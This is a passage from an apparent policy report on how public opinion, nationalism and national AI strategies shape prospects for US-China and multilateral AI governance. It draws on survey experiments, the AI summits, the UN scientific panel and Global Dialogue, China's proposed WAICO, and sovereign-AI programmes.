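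Recent studies used different designs, so they can't confirm or overturn these results. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey on military AI in nine countries, Americans rated six military uses at 4.88 on average, where 7 meant completely appropriate. The uses ranged from planning evacuation routes to identifying targets for air strikes. Americans also agreed more with statements about AI's risks (5.30) than with those about its benefits (4.55). As in 2019, many people seem to worry about AI but still want their armed forces to use it.

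Zhang and Zu, in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, asked 199 Americans whether the government should encourage or restrict a new technology, either AI or electric vehicles. Respondents preferred American technology. When the technology was advanced, support averaged 3.5 if it was American, 2.9 if it came from a friendly country and 2.6 if it came from a competitor. The survey was a pilot for a study of 2,200 people in each of the United States and China, and its results for friendly countries differed depending on whether they were democracies. If the larger study confirms the pattern, it might be hard to persuade even people who support common rules to accept a shared AI system.

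### Why hawks can make peace more cheaply

Voters may care more about who proposes an agreement than about the argument for it. In the spring of 2017, Mattes and Weeks (2018) had 1,200 Americans read about a fictional President Richards, who faced a tense rivalry with China in the Arctic in 2027. Some read that he was a hawk and others that he was a dove. He then either withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises or left things as they were.

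Withdrawing raised disapproval of both kinds of president, by 35 percentage points for the dove but only 12 for the hawk. This 23-point gap is the "hawk's advantage". People were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk chose it, and they also came to see the hawk as a moderate. If China responded by taking advantage of the United States, both presidents lost support, but the dove lost more. If China responded with friendship, the hawk gained support and the dove still lost support.

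The size of the gap may not carry over to AI. In the experiment, President Richards made a concession without getting a promise in return, whereas an AI agreement would bind both sides, so it should be less unpopular. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) acknowledges that earlier evidence on the hawk's advantage was mixed. Still, the experiment suggests that a president with Trump's reputation could win public support for an AI deal with Xi Jinping more easily than a conciliatory president could.

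A hawkish reputation can make it harder for a leader to get a rival country to reciprocate concessions. In experiments in 2021, Americans read that a Russian leader had closed one of his country's seven Arctic bases. About 30% wanted the United States to reduce its own bases in return if the leader was a hawk, compared with 46% if he was a dove, because people doubted that a hawk wanted peace. When Russia was described as the stronger power in the Arctic, fewer than 20% wanted to respond in kind, whatever the leader's reputation. Support rose to 44% when a larger Russian withdrawal left the United States stronger.

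Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. Voters know less about foreign affairs than their leader, so they use the leader's reputation to judge whether a deal is wise. In an autocracy, the public can't remove the leader, and the senior officials who might be able to are usually well informed, so a dove is freer to pursue peace. Agreement should therefore be easiest between a hawk who faces elections and a dove who does not, such as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev at the end of the Cold War, or Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt in the late 1970s.

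Both of Goldfien's cases have this pairing and both succeeded, so they can't show how often it fails. But if the theory is right, an AI agreement between the United States and China depends more on whether Xi wants it than on whether he could persuade the Chinese public to accept it.

### What a dove has to pay

Doves have also concluded agreements with rivals. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, use a formal model and four American arms control treaties to explain how. In their model, a country spends a share m of its resources on its military and its rival spends a share M. Each politician's satisfaction is

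(1 − m) + g × m/(m + M).

The first part is what remains for other purposes. The second is the country's share of some international good, such as influence, multiplied by g, the value the politician places on that good. Hawks have a higher g than doves.

Suppose that both countries spend 20% of their resources on their militaries and negotiate a treaty to cut this to 10%. With illustrative values of g, the formula gives these results:

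| Politician | No treaty | Both countries cut | Only the home country cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove (g = 0.45) | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Hawk (g = 1.25) | 1.43 | 1.53 | 1.32 |

A dovish president wants to spend less anyway, and so gains from the treaty even if the rival cheats. When such a president calls the treaty safe, senators can't tell whether the rival is trustworthy or the president simply wants spending cuts. They don't have this doubt about a hawkish president, who gains only if the rival keeps the treaty.

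Defence specialists in Congress can reassure their colleagues about a treaty because they have better information and are usually more hawkish. A dovish president can win their endorsement by promising a "ratification premium", which is extra military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. According to Kreps and colleagues, a specialist who is hawkish enough can persuade other senators even if those senators know about the bargain.

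The four treaties fit this account. Richard Nixon and George W. Bush, both Republicans, easily won approval for theirs. Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, came close to winning approval for the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty by offering more defence spending, but a series of crises then worsened American views of the Soviet Union. Barack Obama won approval for the New START treaty in 2010 after agreeing to a major modernisation of the US nuclear arsenal.

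Party loyalty could produce the same pattern. Democratic senators have generally supported arms control, so a Republican president could count on votes from both parties, while a Democratic president had to win over Republicans who also had a partisan reason to refuse. Kreps and colleagues accept that hawkishness and partisanship may be impossible to tell apart here.

A conciliatory president could try to win support for an AI treaty in the same way, perhaps by spending more on military systems it doesn't cover. The respondents in Zhang and Dafoe's survey would probably have seen little contradiction in that. But such spending might weaken an AI treaty more than a missile treaty. Negotiators can count missiles of one kind and leave other weapons alone, but the same general-purpose model may serve both a company and an army, so spending outside the treaty could undo much of what the treaty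 achieved.

### Kinds of nationalism and a sense of global identity

Experiments on identity test more directly whether nationalism makes people hostile to cooperation. In *Nationalisms in International Politics* (2022), the political scientist Kathleen Powers argues that the answer depends on what people think members of a nation owe one another. Some value unity and see the nation almost as a family whose members are alike, while others value equality and see it as a partnership of peers who return favours.

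Powers combined experiments in the United States with surveys of the European public and elites. According to Dartmouth, where she teaches, she concludes that unity increases support for conflict with outsiders and undermines trust and cooperation within a region, while equality makes people less militaristic and more willing to cooperate on security. People who value equality might, for instance, accept foreign inspections of their country's data centres if the other side accepted as many.

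E-International Relations' *Review* of the book praises Powers for challenging the belief that nationalism is inherently violent, but objects that she replaces it with another doubtful belief, that nationalism has one cooperative kind and one competitive kind. Miller's contrast between liberal and authoritarian nationalism is open to a similar objection. A movement may appeal to equality among citizens in one speech and to a united people in the next, which makes it hard to predict a government's conduct from its type of nationalism.

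Ordinary nationalists, like some of their leaders, may welcome ties with a rival. More nationalistic Filipinos were no more worried than others about their country's territorial dispute with China, and were more likely to consider economic relations with China important.

In a real-money experiment published in 2011, the social scientist Nancy Buchan and colleagues studied the opposite attitude, a sense of belonging to the world. Participants came from Argentina, Iran, Italy, Russia, South Africa and the United States. Each could keep tokens or put them in a local pool or a worldwide pool shared with people in other countries.

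| Use of one token | Return to the giver | Total return to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 1 | 1 |
| Local pool of 4 people | 0.5 | 2 |
| Worldwide pool of 12 people | 0.25 | 3 |

The group did best if everyone gave to the worldwide pool, but each person earned most by keeping every token. People who identified more strongly with the world gave more to the worldwide pool, even after the researchers accounted for how much they expected others to give. Expecting others to give therefore does not fully explain their larger contributions.

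The researchers did not assign people their identities, so some other trait, such as general kindness, may explain part of the link. The game also left out what worries governments most about AI, that one party could use the shared gains to threaten another. The game is better evidence about sharing the benefits of AI than about accepting limits on it.

### What people in seven countries want

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about AI rules (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

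People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. Their preference for international rules was about a quarter as large, though it was stronger for AI in warfare than in workplaces or policing. Nearly 40% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the results were similar among those who passed.

People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that opinion reflects each country's competitive position, as it does on trade. Support for international rules would then be weakest in China and the United States, the two countries whose consent matters most.

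Chinese respondents may also have been cautious in their answers. But their government publicly promotes global AI governance, so those who preferred national rules were not simply repeating the official position. They may trust their government because it already regulates AI heavily.

Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents whether their country should work with others on global problems even if this reduced its sovereignty. That question comes close to measuring nationalism. Respondents who agreed preferred international AI rules more strongly than those who did not, but left-wing and right-wing respondents did not differ. The result supports the view that nationalism, rather than conservative economics, makes people wary of international AI rules.

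However, the proposals said only that rules would apply "at the international level", which could mean a common technical standard or a single authority with power over every government. A respondent who supported such rules might still object to Chinese inspectors in an American laboratory, so the survey is better evidence of support for less demanding forms of shared governance than for more demanding ones.

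### American opinion and the party divide

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but many do not feel strongly about it. In a June 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of adults considered American leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Among Republicans, 54% considered it extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. The gap between age groups was larger, at 56% of people aged 65 and over and 26% of those under 30.

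RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* shows that people more familiar with AI consider U.S. leadership in it more important. If familiarity causes this attitude, demand for American leadership could grow as more people use the technology. But *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that a March 2026 poll found more support for AI guardrails than for leading China in technology. A coalition of creative organisations that campaigns for limits on AI commissioned that poll.

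In Pew's survey, 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, and 33% were unsure. The belief that China leads could make it harder to win public support for an agreement. In the Arctic experiment, few Americans would respond to a small Russian concession when their country was weaker.

American attitudes to China itself have softened. In 2023, more than a third of respondents to a poll by Third Way, a centre-left think tank, called the country an enemy. That share fell by seven points in 2025 and has stayed below its 2023 level, according to Third Way's *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (2026). The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026) reports that a June 2025 poll, taken during a trade war, still found fairly broad support for diplomatic cooperation.

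Sharing technology is much less popular. American Compass, a conservative think tank, found that most Americans were sceptical of it, although even people it classed as "China Hawks" preferred closer economic cooperation to further separation by 55% to 24%. In polls from late 2023, Americans supported a joint ban with China on AI in drone warfare by 59% to 20%, but 71% disapproved of Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China, including 78% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats. Mutual limits may therefore win public support more easily than a joint laboratory, although governments would find the limits harder to verify.

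Republicans and Democrats differ more over membership of international organisations. *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) reports four experiments with Americans during Trump's first term. Candidates who proposed leaving an imperfect organisation tended to gain support among Republicans and lose it among Democrats. Describing an exit as good for American interests increased support for it, mainly among independents. Even so, many people wanted to stay in organisations they considered flawed, perhaps because they disliked giving up something their country already had. Public opinion might therefore be less of a threat to an AI agreement already in force than to one that senators are still debating whether to join.

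In a poll of 25 countries that the same centre published in October 2025, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. People in other countries might resist an agreement that Washington and Beijing drew up alone, even if they support international rules.

### Evidence from China

Good evidence on Chinese opinion is scarce. One exception is the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* (2024), which covers 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, many of whose graduates later hold influential positions. In April 2024, about 61% of the students disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 26% agreed.

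These students were not especially afraid of AI. About 80% expected it to do more good than harm, and only 17% thought it could threaten the human race. About 43% opposed a worldwide six-month pause in developing large systems, while 35% supported one, but 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI. When they called for cooperation, they may have been thinking of ordinary accidents and misuse. If so, they might support a channel for communicating about incidents but not a limit on the most powerful models.

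The 61% figure probably overstates support for cooperation. Students who expected AI to be unsafe whatever the two governments did would also have disagreed with the statement. To be paid, students had to give their account details for the messaging service WeChat, which may have discouraged answers that contradicted government policy. The Jamestown Foundation points out that Beijing favours both regulation and cooperation. Students at two elite universities also aren't representative of the whole country.

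Myrick and Wang, in *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, tested a different worry, that division in the United States encourages its rivals. They surveyed 2,046 Chinese adults and had half of them read texts, adapted from Chinese media, about extreme partisanship in American politics. The texts did not make readers more supportive of an assertive foreign policy or lead them to see the United States as weaker. But many people in both groups already wanted China to be more assertive towards the United States. Myrick and Wang also warn that polarisation can make it harder for the United States to keep its international commitments. That could deter Beijing from an AI agreement even if polarisation does not make the Chinese public more hostile.

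### How far opinion binds governments

Most voters pay little attention to arms control. Just before the Senate voted on New START in December 2010, most Americans supported the treaty, but 52% had heard only a little about it and 31% had heard nothing. When so few people pay attention, a president has plenty of freedom, but senators can also block a popular treaty without much fear of losing votes, especially if its opponents care more about the subject than its supporters do.

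The policies of the major powers also suggest that public opinion on AI has had limited influence so far. Lundgren and Tallberg judge that, of the approaches they consider, the American emphasis on innovation and industry-led rules fits public preferences worst, even among Americans. They expect such policies to meet growing resistance, but their survey can't test this prediction because it measured opinion only once.

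Politicians may also have reason to sound tougher than their voters. Friedman's *Issue Image Tradeoffs* (2022) found that American voters associate hawkish positions with strong leadership, even after accounting for whether they agree with those positions. A candidate could therefore gain votes by promising to beat China in AI, although many of the same voters would prefer an agreement. If the winner then wanted an agreement, Mattes and Weeks's experiment suggests that they might be well placed to negotiate one.

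Political scientists disagree about how much public opinion constrains foreign policy. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think a leader can use an exit from an international organisation to attract voters who already distrust international cooperation, though they do not claim that American leaders decide whether to leave by consulting polls. Leaders could use opinion on AI in the same way. Most people have no settled view on how many inspections a treaty should require, so a nationalist leader could turn a technical dispute into a question of national independence, and a leader who wanted an agreement could present it as protection against a foreign threat.

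Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, so public opinion limits them less directly. Goldfien's argument implies that senior officials would judge an AI agreement on their own information, not on the leader's reputation. A survey of those officials would be more useful than one of students or the general public, but researchers are least likely to reach them.

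## National AI policies and the multilateral forums, 2023 to 2026

The agreements governments sign are better evidence of their intentions than opinion polls of their citizens. Since 2023, states have discussed common rules for AI at four summits, at the United Nations and in talks on a new organisation in Shanghai. Nearly everything they have agreed to is at the lowest level of shared governance, in which governments promise to talk and give up almost nothing.

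### From safety to opportunity at the AI summits

The British government held the first summit, on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They included the United States, China, Modi's India and Erdoğan's Türkiye. All the signatories promised to study the risks and to keep meeting.

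The commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were slightly more demanding. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, and 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing such risks. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement.

The French hosts of the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, replaced "safety" in the title with "action". About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and neglected national security. Nationalism is a poor explanation for the British refusal, since Labour was in government.

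The American refusal was part of a wider policy change. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation to the next summit. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) recalled that Vice President JD Vance had used his Paris speech to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity.

By the time India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, many other governments had made the same change. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the meeting as a decisive shift in focus from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits. This time the United States signed the summit's statement, the New Delhi Declaration. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, China, the EU and the other members of the G7 group of rich democracies also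 endorsed it.

| Summit | Main text endorsed by | United States | China | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Severe risks from the most capable models |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries | Refused | Signed | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
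| New Delhi, 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed | Access, growth and social benefits |

The declaration attracted many signatures partly because it required little of its signatories. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), it contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* adds that it stressed respect for national sovereignty. At the same summit, Kratsios told delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). He could still sign the declaration because it did not establish any such governance.

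### The United Nations panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024, the members of the United Nations agreed in the Global Digital Compact to set up a scientific panel that would assess the evidence on AI every year and a Global Dialogue where governments would discuss it. Joe Biden's administration joined the consensus, having sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI six months earlier.

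The Trump administration opposed the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. In February 2026, a month after Trump's memorandum on leaving 66 international bodies, it forced a recorded vote on the panel's 40 proposed members. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, though Ukraine supported the panel and objected only to the expert Russia had nominated. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

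The vote doesn't fit a simple division between nationalists and internationalists. Only two countries voted against the panel, so Modi's India, Erdoğan's Türkiye and Milei's Argentina must each have supported it, abstained or not voted.

The American representative objected on grounds of sovereignty and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also described AI as one of the technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century.

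The appeal to sovereignty seems out of proportion to what the panel can do. It has no power over any government, and its co-chairs declined even to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise its evidence. A better argument for the American position is that a harmless body can lead to a powerful one. On an international law blog, Magliveras (2026) considers what would happen if the United Nations asked the panel to draft a legal instrument on AI. A government that opposes such an instrument has reason to object to the panel early.

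The last American reason, strategic competition, is ordinary rivalry that any leading power might cite. But the United States was already competing with China over AI in 2024, when Biden's government supported the Compact. The reversal came after the government changed, which suggests that nationalism accounts for at least part of it. Trump himself attacked global regulation of AI in November 2026.

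The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises its main findings. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The length of software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel also warned that it may be too late to act on a danger by the time evidence of it is clear.

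The Global Dialogue met for the first time on 6–7 July, also in Geneva. More than 3,000 participants attended, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States attended despite its vote, but sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

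The meeting produced a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. The consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked "capacity-building" first, meaning help with computing power, skills and institutions, while most other groups put safety first. The priorities of governments in Geneva therefore had little to do with limiting the most powerful AI. A poor country that has no advanced models may reasonably worry more about being left out than about a race among the countries that have them.

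Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when other opportunities for cooperation are declining. Tanner and colleagues report that in a private discussion later in July, several specialists thought the Dialogue had given developing countries their first real chance to shape global AI governance, while others found it abstract. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

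### China's new organisation

While the United States was objecting to the United Nations' work on AI, China was founding its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories. Five more countries, including Iran and Viet Nam, sent representatives to sign on 31 July, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

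Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to demands from the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. At the conference that followed the signing, he said that AI should be a "symphony of global collaboration" and no country's "solo performance", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO is independent of the United Nations, but the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

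The agreement covers only civilian AI. According to Magliveras, WAICO's functions include matching countries that need AI services with countries that can supply them, training officials, encouraging open-source software, and coordinating national rules and technical standards. None of these involves inspecting a laboratory or limiting a model. WAICO will have a Secretariat and a Council in which every member has a seat.

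The Council is supposed to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can make a decision, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. In an organisation of 38 countries, 18 votes could be enough. Nationalist governments might dislike majority voting more than anything else in the agreement, but it matters little unless the Council tries to adopt binding rules. A state can also leave with at least a year's notice.

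WAICO is not yet fully operational. The standing committee of China's legislature approved ratification of the agreement to establish it on 6 November (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify, that 38 countries had become founding members and that work to set up the organisation was continuing (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Magliveras warns that with such a low threshold, the organisation could start work with hardly any members.

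In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues report, specialists saw WAICO as more about appearances than clear commitments, and noted that no Western country had joined. This may underrate WAICO, because dozens of governments that want cheap models, training and data centres now have an organisation that offers to help, and China will be able to influence the technical standards those governments adopt.

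China supports international cooperation but has long tried to depend less on other countries. Chatham House attributes this effort to China's history and American restrictions on its access to advanced chips. Since 2019, US-led controls have prevented the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines, and the Chinese state has funded efforts to build its own. The Communist Party also urges Chinese firms to replace Western AI technology with products from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

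These two policies are compatible because WAICO would let China export its technology without revealing how its best models work or accepting a limit on them. An organisation that required either would conflict with self-reliance, and China has not proposed one.

### Sovereign AI

Many other governments want more control over their AI. Sovereign AI programmes range from trying to build everything at home, including chips and software, to letting only domestic suppliers handle the most sensitive data. Chatham House thinks full self-sufficiency is unachievable for any country except possibly China. Most governments therefore aim to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers.

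The EU has one of the most ambitious programmes. The American companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about 70% of the European cloud storage market. The European Commission has set aside billions of euros for "AI gigafactories" (very large computing centres). ASML has invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral. In November 2025, French President Emmanuel Macron and German Chancellor Friedrich Merz hosted a summit on digital sovereignty.

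A nationalist government in one country can push others towards sovereign AI even when their leaders don't share its outlook. Neither Macron nor Merz is a nationalist, but American conduct has done much to persuade them to pursue sovereign AI. In February 2025, the Trump administration threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink during negotiations over minerals. Later that year, after American sanctions, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to email and cloud services. In a March 2026 poll, 86% of Europeans considered it plausible that Washington would suddenly restrict their access to technology.

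India's programme grew more out of military concerns. According to Chatham House, the Indian government worries about strategic dependence and believes that its high-tech equipment underperformed in recent clashes with Pakistan. It has created a technology fund and expanded a scheme to support domestic defence companies. India has also built its own national digital identity and payment systems, which other developing countries copy. But it welcomes foreign investment too, and American technology companies have pledged billions of dollars for AI in India.

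The United Arab Emirates depends even more on a foreign partner. An institute in Abu Dhabi has trained the Falcon models, but the country's largest AI project is a data-centre campus announced with the United States in May 2025. The campus needs American chips. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in 2026 that the United States had relaxed its chip restrictions for the Emirates after their support in the Iran conflict. Washington can also tighten those restrictions to punish the Emirates, so they have only partial control over their "sovereign" computing power.

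The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents rejecting global governance as a way to pursue "real AI sovereignty", which the administration wants other countries to achieve with American technology. But when European governments considered favouring their own suppliers in military contracts, Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned that Washington would object to any exclusion of American companies. European leaders increasingly use "sovereignty" to mean independence from American suppliers, while the US government uses it to mean freedom from international rules.

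In *Global AI governance essential in a divided world*, an article for the state-owned newspaper China Daily, Kettemann (2026) argues that full AI sovereignty is impossible because data, models and harms all cross borders. He proposes that countries keep control of critical infrastructure and military uses while cooperating on safety research and on the most powerful models. Most nationalists could accept keeping that control, but the cooperation would be harder to accept because the most powerful models also have the greatest military value.

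### Patriotic tech

Chatham House uses the term "patriotic tech" for companies that present their work as a service to the nation. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter objecting to the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to speed up military use of AI, and Google limited its involvement. Several large American technology companies now work openly on military projects. Palantir, a software company that works for the armed forces, said in a 2026 manifesto that Silicon Valley's engineers have an "affirmative obligation" to help defend the country.

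Companies have commercial reasons to talk this way, since military budgets are growing quickly. They also face government pressure, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders American agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. China's doctrine of "civil–military fusion" makes the relationship more explicit by requiring private companies to help modernise the armed forces. In Europe, the founders of new defence companies such as Germany's Helsing often give European independence as a motive, so their loyalty is not necessarily to a nation-state.

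Patriotic tech makes the more demanding forms of shared governance harder to achieve. If a laboratory trains models for both hospitals and the air force, a foreign inspector who checks its computing power may learn military secrets. An agreement that covers only civilian AI, as WAICO's does, would leave out much of what rivals fear. Chatham House warns that when governments and companies depend on each other, both may feel pressure to remove safeguards and deploy harmful systems too soon.

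### Are these programmes creating blocs?

One reading of these developments is that the world is dividing into American and Chinese camps. In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including the EU, Germany and Milei's Argentina. Tanner and colleagues report that some specialists feared Pax Silica and WAICO together would deepen the division.

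Membership does not yet follow that pattern. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Brazil, another founding member of WAICO, attended the G7 summit in June as a partner country. Some companies combine American and Chinese models, or use Chinese ones because they are cheaper or easier to obtain.

National AI strategies don't fall into two camps either. Singh (2026), in *Global cooperation on AI governance under way*, describes a computer analysis of the topics in more than 70 of them. EU countries formed one cluster, which balanced competitiveness against ethical and social concerns. Latin American countries formed another, and Spain belonged to both. Neither the United States nor China clustered with any other country. This is evidence against ideological blocs, but the analysis covers only what governments write about, and blocs could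 still form around whose chips governments buy.

Belonging to both organisations is easy while neither demands much. It would become harder if Washington made access to its chips or models depend on staying out of Chinese institutions. Governments already have reason to worry about access. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026, many members of Pax Silica sought reassurance that they could keep using the best American systems.

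### Do they give middle powers more influence?

A more hopeful view is that a country with its own AI industry has bargaining power and can press for common rules. India tried to do this at its AI Impact Summit. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many participants hoped for a way for middle powers to shape AI, but that some left with mixed feelings because the week had produced much investment and few binding commitments.

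India got the United States and China to endorse the same text a year after the United States refused to sign in Paris. That was a diplomatic achievement, but neither power had to change its policy. By the panel's figures, all other countries together have about 10% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, which gives them little leverage over how the two powers train their models.

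The Netherlands and the EU have leverage of another kind. No other company can yet match ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines, so the Netherlands could in principle demand safety conditions in return for access to them. In practice, it has restricted sales to China under American pressure and joined Pax Silica. The EU can set rules for any company that wants European customers, and it did so in its AI Act. All 27 member governments endorsed the Act in February 2024, including Viktor Orbán's in Hungary, so a nationalist government can accept binding AI rules from an international body. But the Trump administration has threatened tariffs over European regulation of American technology companies, and the EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months.

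The evidence suggests that sovereign AI programmes may help middle powers obtain technology on better terms, but they haven't yet led either the United States or China to accept a limit it would otherwise have refused.

Outside the EU, binding rules have made little progress. The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Magliveras found in August 2026 that no country had ratified it.

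| Arrangement | Participants | What governments accept | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | 91 countries and organisations in 2026 | Voluntary initiatives | 1 |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 163 delegations in Geneva | Shared evidence and discussion | 1 |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | Contributions to a budget and coordination of civilian policy | 1, with a mandate to attempt 2 |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | Non-binding cooperation on supply chains | 1, among partners only |
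| Council of Europe treaty | No ratifications by August 2026 | Common legal principles | 2, if it takes effect |
| EU AI Act | 27 countries | Binding common law | 2 |

### A crisis or a dispersed system

Most of this record fits Chatham House's expectation that durable governance may come only after a crisis. Besides the interests of the two leading powers, it points to a large imbalance of resources. It compares an industry estimate of $527 billion in 2026 capital spending by the largest data-centre companies with the €1 billion the EU allocated to implement and enforce its AI Act. It also argues that falling trust in science, media and government makes it harder for countries to agree on how dangerous AI is, and that without that agreement they are unlikely to accept costly rules.

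For *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026), Turbov's team at the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine major international bodies, covering about a decade. Bodies with very different members had arrived at similar priorities, such as accountability for automated decisions, data protection and help for workers, although the researchers had expected to find fragmentation.

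Turbov uses the term "functional equivalence" to mean that different rules can do the same job. On transparency, for example, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials who must authorise an AI system's use, while the Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union asks for explanations that make sense in local terms. All three approaches should allow people to examine and challenge a decision. Countries that recognised one another's rules as equivalent could cooperate without adopting the same law, which should appeal to governments that guard their independence.

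Turbov expects such a system to last because it doesn't depend on a single bargain. If a quarrel blocks one forum, governments can continue in another. He also thinks hosting discussions brings influence. ASEAN has drawn the United States, China and India into separate AI projects with it, and the 2019 principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) later became a baseline for the G20 group of large economies.

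His evidence is strongest for everyday uses of AI in areas such as health, education and public services. In these areas, one country's rules can work reasonably well even if another has none. Limits on transformative AI are different, because a single state outside the agreement could build what the others had agreed not to. No alternative forum can get around a refusal by the United States or China. Similar priorities in policy documents are also weak evidence of cooperation, since governments can endorse accountability without letting anyone inspect their laboratories.

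Turbov and Chatham House may therefore both be right, but about different forms of governance. Common standards can spread gradually among countries that trade with one another and copy one another's laws, while verified limits need the consent of the United States and China. The specialists cited by Tanner and colleagues doubted that even the General Assembly's autumn meetings would achieve much unless those two countries first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents involving models that anyone can download.

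## Who promotes a national AI race and which nationalists want limits

American officials often justify their opposition to joint limits by saying that the United States is in a race with China. Security researchers, technology companies and Democratic officials did much to establish that belief, and some of the best-known American nationalists now want to restrain AI. A change of government is therefore less likely to remove the belief than if it came mainly from nationalism.

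### How the race entered American policy

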